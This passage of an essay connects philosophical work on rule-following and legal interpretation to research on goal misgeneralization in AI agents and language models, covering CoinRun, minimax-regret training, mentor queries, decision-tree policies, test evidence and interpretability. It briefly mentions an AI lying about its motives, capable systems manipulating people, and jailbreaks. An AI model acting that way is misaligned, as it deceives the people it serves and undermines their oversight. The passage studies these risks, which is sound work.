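Teaching makes this much less likely. A teacher and a learner both assume there is one thing to be learned, so if they disagree about an animal, at least one of them must be wrong. They look for a cause, such as distance, bad light or colour blindness. If they can't find one, they may ask other people and usually accept the majority view. On Pettit's account, they treat that view as evidence about the animal and don't accept it just to avoid conflict. People can then try to use a word correctly and know they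 might fail.

Pettit compares this to a group of friends who know a route across a mountain park. None of them could draw or describe it, but at each landmark they can usually tell which way to go next, and if one of them goes wrong, the others will notice. Alexander Miller has suggested that Pettit's account may be circular because it presupposes the rule-following it is meant to explain. In the version given here, people only need to act as if there were a common pattern to learn, and need not have thought about it. The account helps explain why people extend rules in similar ways, though it doesn't refute Kripke's sceptic.

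A trained network has something like the pigeon's sensitivity, and it gets corrections during training, but its weights usually stay fixed afterward. A person who starts calling wolves tigroos will soon be corrected and stop. A language model can accept a correction within a conversation, but it will make the same mistake with the next user unless its developers train it again.

Teachers also help by choosing their examples. Suppose a pupil initially thinks that "add 2 throughout" and "add 2 up to 1000, then add 4" are equally likely, and all the examples on the board are below 500. Examples drawn at random from that range would leave the odds unchanged. But a helpful teacher who had the second rule in mind would probably show where it changes. If the pupil thinks such a teacher would do so nine times out of ten, the lack of an example above 1000 makes the first rule ten times as likely as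 the second. The pupil is relying on knowledge of how teachers behave, which is not part of the examples.

The order of examples matters too. Lake and Baroni taught their participants each function word separately before combining the words. In a different task, people learn rules better when similar examples come in blocks than when they are mixed. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* found the same advantage in a network with meta-learning.

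### No vehicles in the park

Correction works best when people agree about most cases and only need to sort out a few mistakes, but sometimes careful people with all the facts still disagree. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example in 1958 of a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule clearly applies to cars, but it is unclear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Lon Fuller replied with the case of a working military truck that some people want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but few people would think the rule was meant to keep it out.

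People usually settle such a case by asking what the rule is for. If the purpose is to protect people on the paths, a truck fixed to a pedestal is harmless, while a fast bicycle might not be. If the purpose is quiet, the bicycle is fine too. So people can use the purpose to decide a case that the word "vehicle" leaves open, but only if they agree on what the purpose is.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares the past decisions that guide a judge with the training data of an AI model. Both come from past cases and have to guide new ones. Hart thought that when rules and past decisions don't settle a case, a court has to weigh the competing interests. Ronald Dworkin also accepted that several outcomes can fit the past decisions equally well, but held that the judge should then choose among them on grounds of principle.

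A court's decision also changes the record. If a judge allows bicycles in the park and gives reasons, later judges have to take the decision into account, and cyclists can rely on it. The ruling gives people who disagreed about bicycles a shared answer, even if nothing in the original rule required that answer. When a language model decides a hard case for one user, its answer doesn't bind the model in the next conversation. Developers can explain the purposes of their rules in training documents, but to get an effect like precedent, they would also have to collect the model's decisions on hard cases, judge them, and feed them back into training.

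### Where people differ and models resemble them

People don't always extend rules the same way, even in simple tasks. Lake and Baroni asked 29 other participants to guess the meanings of seven instructions in an invented language without showing them any examples. Seventeen gave the same pattern of answers, with one colour for each word, in the same order as the words. All but two of the 29 gave every instruction a different meaning. This resembles *mutual exclusivity*, the assumption that a thing with a name doesn't need another, which helps children learn words. *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning* (2019) notes that most people extend invented words in this way without instruction, while its network had to learn to do so from many practice tasks.

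Networks can pick up such habits from people's answers. When Lake and Baroni trained a network on the participants' guesses, it gave the most common human pattern in 65 per cent of samples, while 59 per cent of the participants gave that pattern. Large language models learn from a far bigger record of human habits, which includes dictionaries, lessons, corrections, arguments about words and judges' reasons for their decisions. So although a language model has never grown up among people who corrected it, it has learned from written records of such corrections. This training probably explains much of why models use ordinary words as people do. It gives less reason to expect models to match people in cases that people have hardly written about, or on features that people find too obvious to mention.

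In some of those cases there may be no correct answer to learn. Carlsmith's example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People can start from the same moral practices and extend them to different conclusions, and perhaps none of these is objectively right. People may still care a great deal how an AI system extends those practices, and want it to reason in a way they recognise as theirs. But they may not know exactly what that way is, or may disagree about it.

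Carlsmith doesn't think an AI needs to share human concepts exactly. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest whenever it matters, and an AI with a slightly inhuman idea of honesty might be too. An AI that killed people or lied about its motives would be doing wrong on any ordinary understanding. Carlsmith is more worried about manipulation, because a very capable system could influence people in ways they don't understand. People would need the system to extend the concept of manipulation as they would, in cases where they couldn't check the result.

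## Training and testing that narrow the possible extensions

A developer can't check every case a system will meet, but can choose which cases to include in training. In CoinRun, randomizing the coin's position in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. The researchers knew to vary the coin's position because they already suspected that the agents were heading for the end of the level. A developer who hasn't thought of the rival goal won't know which cases to add.

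### Training levels that separate rival goals

Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues propose a way around this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a training level *distinguishing* if a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can do badly on the intended goal in that level. If a mouse is meant to find cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the corner, a maze with the cheese in the corner is not distinguishing, because going to the corner earns the full reward, but most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are.

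Ordinary training maximises the average reward, so it can leave a wrong goal in place if the levels that distinguish it from the right one are rare. Suppose reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of the mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner, and never reaches the cheese by accident in those mazes, averages 0.99. Real training runs rarely find the exact optimum, and one that stops within 0.02 of it could produce this mouse.

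The alternative is to use *regret*, which is the best possible score in a level minus the score the policy gets there. The corner mouse has a regret of 0 in 99 per cent of the mazes and 1 in the rest. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. In practice, a second program keeps picking levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. For the corner mouse, these are the rare mazes with the cheese elsewhere, which can come to make up much of the training even if nobody has identified the corner as a rival goal beforehand.

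Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works if training brings the policy's worst-case regret close to the smallest possible value. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in every level, so that value is zero. A policy within 0.02 of it falls short of optimal by at most 0.02 in any level, and therefore in any later mix of levels. The guarantee covers every distribution shift within the range of levels the program can choose from, but none outside it.

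They tested the idea in three grid games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In most training levels, the cheese lay in the corner in the first game and on a dish in the second, while the third game had 3 keys and 10 chests. The third game's test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of the levels in the first and third games and about 1 per cent in the second. The 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun therefore does not apply to all games.

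In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1 per cent of the levels were distinguishing ones. The most powerful method could alter copies of useful levels and was given the highest possible score in each. It succeeded in all three games at every share above zero that was tested. But developers usually don't know the highest possible score and have to estimate it from the best score an agent has reached so far. With such estimates, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys, probably because agents seldom reach a high score by chance when there are few chests. When there were no distinguishing levels to begin with, the method succeeded only if its alterations could create some.

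The approach also assumes that the developer can train in distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct there. The first assumption fails in situations such as Arvan's, in which an AI system really holds power over humanity. The second fails when an engineer labels code and misses subtle bugs. Regret calculated from those labels would be zero for a policy that copied the engineer's mistakes.

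### Keeping more than one candidate goal

A developer can also keep several goals that fit the training record and choose between them later. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) did this in the game *CoinRun* with an agent called ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation"). They first trained it on levels where the coin was always at the end. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without rewards, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. From the old rewards and the new images, the algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end of the level and one for getting the coin.

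One version of the agent, called prudent, pursued the average of the two candidate functions. For the other version, a person chose the correct function by comparing two images, each showing a situation that one of the functions rated highly. The agent then trained on that function for another 100,000 steps. The table shows how often each agent got the coin when the coin was in a random place.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
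|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE, with no human choice | 65.42% |
| ACE after one human choice | 71.70% |

An agent that never looks for the coin still gets it in more than half the levels, because the coin is often in its way. Ordinary training raised that share by less than 4 percentage points, and ACE with the human choice raised it by 16. In one level, the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the end wall. The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels, including those where it died on the way.

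A choice between two images can separate only two candidates. It would not have helped if neither had been the intended goal, so the result depends on how the algorithm finds its candidates. Because the algorithm is proprietary, outsiders cannot easily judge whether it would find the right two in another game. Published methods of the same kind train one model to make several sets of predictions. They require these sets to agree on labelled cases and penalize overlap on unlabelled ones. This is a sensible way to search for rival rules, provided the rules give different answers on some of the unlabelled cases.

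A prudent agent that is unsure which of two goals is right might pursue an average of them. This makes sense if one course of action serves both fairly well, but if the goals conflict completely, the agent can only compromise between the right goal and the wrong one.

### Asking a mentor

An agent that can tell when it needs help can ask for it, adding labels to its record at those points. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a CoinRun agent with the coin always at the end of the level. They then let it hand over single moves to a mentor, a second agent trained with the coin in random places. The first agent asked for help whenever it seemed unsure, for example when its most likely move had a lower probability than in most of its training.

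Across 1,000 levels, help improved the agent's results even when it rarely asked. But it mostly asked at the far wall, after passing the coin, and hardly ever at the coin itself. These methods measure uncertainty about the next move, and an agent heading confidently for the end of the level has no such uncertainty as it jumps over a coin.

The researchers then tried a program that flags unusual observations. This worked better, but only about as well as asking the mentor equally often at random moments. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so the mentor probably had more chances to steer the agent before it passed the coin.

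To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues used the test levels themselves to train two policies for when to ask for help, which a developer normally couldn't do. The policy that saw the screen asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The other policy saw only the first agent's internal features. It asked 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin in view and 13.4 per cent without, mostly near ledges, where the coin often lay.

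They suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, no method that relies on this state could detect that the coin is in the wrong place. But they took features from the second-to-last layer, and earlier layers might still track the coin. In the maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied, the channels that tracked the cheese were about halfway through the network.

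### Policies that people can read

People who can read the rule an agent has learned may see that it is wrong before the agent meets a case that exposes it. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that uses policy gradients to train a decision tree instead of a neural network. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is lava directly ahead, with an action at the end of each branch.

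In one small grid world, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava always covered the same squares. SYMPOL's tree solved this task consistently. But its decision rules showed that it had learned only to keep an empty square on the agent's left, which here meant following the wall, and to avoid lava. No rule steered the agent towards the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, and so did ordinary neural networks. When the researchers retrained the tree with both in random positions, it learned to recognise the goal and walk to it.

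When a decision tree is the agent's whole policy, anyone who reads it can tell what the agent will do in any situation, including those that never occurred in training. But small trees can't do everything networks can. In a simulated moon landing, SYMPOL's trees scored −57 on average and an ordinary network scored 241. Researchers can instead train a network and fit a tree to it afterwards, but in the same simulation such trees scored −150 at best. These trees clearly did not behave like the network, so reading them would not reveal the network's rule.

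In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) gave their agents a list of the objects on the screen and of relations between them, such as distances, then turned each trained policy into a readable decision tree. The tree for the video game Pong exposed a fault in the agent, which largely ignored the ball and went by the height of the opponent's paddle. The game moves that paddle to follow the ball, and the correlation between their heights is above 0.99, so an agent that copies the opponent will usually meet the ball.

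Ordinary networks trained on Pong had the same weakness. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing, the scores of both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. Researchers often examine such networks with importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect a decision. These maps did not reveal the weakness, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed reasonable.

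Removing the opponent from the readable agent's list of objects corrected the agent, which could then play both versions of the game. This changed the training process more than it changed the range of cases, since an agent with no information about the opponent can't rely on it in any situation. The remedy requires someone to decide which information is misleading, and the list must still include everything the task needs. The list used here could not describe a maze, for instance, which an agent would need in Ms. Pac-Man.

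### What a passed test shows

The Pong agents had done well in every test until the opponent was hidden. Passing a test eliminates the rules that would have failed it, but doesn't change the relative odds of the rules that remain.

Suppose a developer has trained a mouse with the cheese always in the corner, and gives a probability of 50 per cent to the rule "go to the corner", 45 per cent to "go to the cheese", and 5 per cent to "go to the cheese in small mazes and to the corner in large ones". The developer then moves the cheese out of the corner in a small maze, and the mouse finds it. This eliminates the first rule and raises the second to 90 per cent and the third to 10 per cent. A thousand more tests in small mazes would not change these figures. One test in a large maze could eliminate the third rule, but would still leave rules that the developer had never listed.

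A test is therefore more valuable when the rules it could eliminate are more probable or would do more harm. In this example, the first test was more valuable than the next thousand. Testing for a very improbable rule might still be worthwhile if using that rule would be disastrous.

Random tests can provide evidence that a system rarely fails, even without a list of the rival rules it might have learned. A system that fails in 1 per cent of cases has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tests in a row, so a system that passes them all probably fails in less than 1 per cent of cases. This estimate applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the tests, and it doesn't identify which cases the system would still fail.

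How well tests predict behaviour in other cases depends on how near those cases are to the tested ones. Brown and Young predicted nearly 90 per cent of their maze agents' clear choices between untested pairs of objects from the agents' choices between tested pairs. Each object in an untested pair had already appeared in about 17 tested pairs, so only the combination was new. Nearness is harder to define for a language model, although Bellot and colleagues calculated bounds that define it exactly for some simple decisions.

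Some questions cannot be tested because nobody can score the answer, such as whether code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer labeling it to notice. For such cases, Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on what is happening inside the agent as one direction for later research.

### Evidence from inside a network

Looking inside a system can help because its mechanism can determine outputs in cases nobody has tested. This is true of a decision tree, and of the toy system whose two numbers gave its output at every position. Researchers usually understand only part of a large network, so they also need evidence that this part functions the same way in a new case.

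Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found a way to check this. In one of their five tasks, a language model has to say whether a price lies between two limits. A correct method compares the price with each limit, and the researchers located activations that carry the steps of this method. They then gave the model unfamiliar versions of the question, for example with a lira sign in place of the dollar sign.

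For each new question, they copied these activations into the model while it was answering an old question it normally got right. If the model now gave the answer it had given to the new question, it was probably still using the same method, so they predicted that its answer to the new question was correct. They scored each predictor by how well it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. On unfamiliar inputs, their predictor improved the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier approaches, which relied on the model's confidence or on activations with no known role in the task.

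This technique can flag a doubtful answer once a question has arrived, but it doesn't solve the developer's original problem of forecasting what the model will do with questions nobody has asked. It also requires researchers to have at least partly worked out the mechanism behind the task. The unfamiliar questions still called for the same method as the familiar ones, so the results don't show how well the technique would work for an open-ended goal such as telling the truth.

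Li and colleagues tried to predict which networks would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. They based their predictions on *attention heads*, the components that determine how much weight a transformer gives to each position in its input, and used the heads that tracked misplaced brackets in familiar strings. On unfamiliar strings, 77 per cent of these heads still tracked misplaced brackets.

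They found a similar pattern in 79 small language models that turned English statements into questions. Given "The man who is tall can sing", a model might move the first auxiliary verb and produce "Is the man who tall can sing?", or move the main auxiliary and produce "Can the man who is tall sing?" The training sentences fitted both rules. Attention patterns on those sentences helped predict which rule a model would follow on other sentences, but disabling the attention heads involved did not change the model's behavior.

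As in the bracket networks, the heads predicted the rule but did not implement it. In the bracket networks, the effect of disabling a head on familiar strings was also only weakly related to its effect on unfamiliar ones. Huang and colleagues, however, found that causal features were better predictors. The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues predicted which of a given model's answers would be correct, while Li and colleagues compared many networks trained on the same task, which most developers of large models do not have.

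### Rival interpretations

The objection to relying on internal evidence is that researchers also interpret a component from finitely many cases. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model translates English into Spanish and must choose a masculine or feminine word for "the". In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine word. The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model guesses people's gender from their job, or it might detect men, in which case the model only expresses the gender given in the text.

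The neuron's activity on the training data fits both interpretations, just as the CoinRun record fitted both an agent seeking the coin and one seeking the end of the level. As with CoinRun, testing a case where the two differ, such as a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor, would separate them. It wouldn't rule out other interpretations that nobody has thought of.

Such interpretations often fail to carry over to other kinds of input. Many researchers use *sparse autoencoders*, which re-express a network's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers found a feature for refusing requests in chat-formatted text, but it did not generalise to ordinary web text. Strengthening or weakening a feature can also work on some inputs but fail or have side effects on others. Lee and colleagues conclude that such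 interventions are not yet reliable enough to correct a model's faults.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) set out which kinds of evidence support which claims. If researchers can predict from a model's activations whether it will refuse a request, they have shown only that the activations contain that information. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, they have shown that the change has this effect on the prompts they tried. That result doesn't establish that they found the mechanism of refusal, or that the change would stop a new kind of *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards.

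A claim about how the model would have responded to a particular prompt if its activations had been different needs even stronger evidence. Yet researchers often draw conclusions this strong from correlations alone. Joshi and colleagues also cite work in which automatically written descriptions of features scored well even when the structure they described was random.

On this account, evidence narrows the possible explanations to a group that would all produce the same observations, and a new kind of interaction can narrow the group further. For example, a magnetised iron filing and an unmagnetised one may look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Looking inside a network can similarly give a developer new evidence. Two networks that gave identical answers in every test may have visibly different attention patterns, which would give the developer a reason to expect different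 behaviour elsewhere and an idea of where to test for it.

This answers part of Arvan's objection that studying a model's internals also yields evidence from only a small subset of cases. The evidence is finite, but it can distinguish rules that no practical number of further outputs would distinguish. How well it does this depends on what varies in the data. Joshi and colleagues describe a type of autoencoder that provably recovers separate concepts from pairs of texts that differ in some respects. If the texts' tone and topic always change together, even this method can't show whether a recovered concept is tone or topic.
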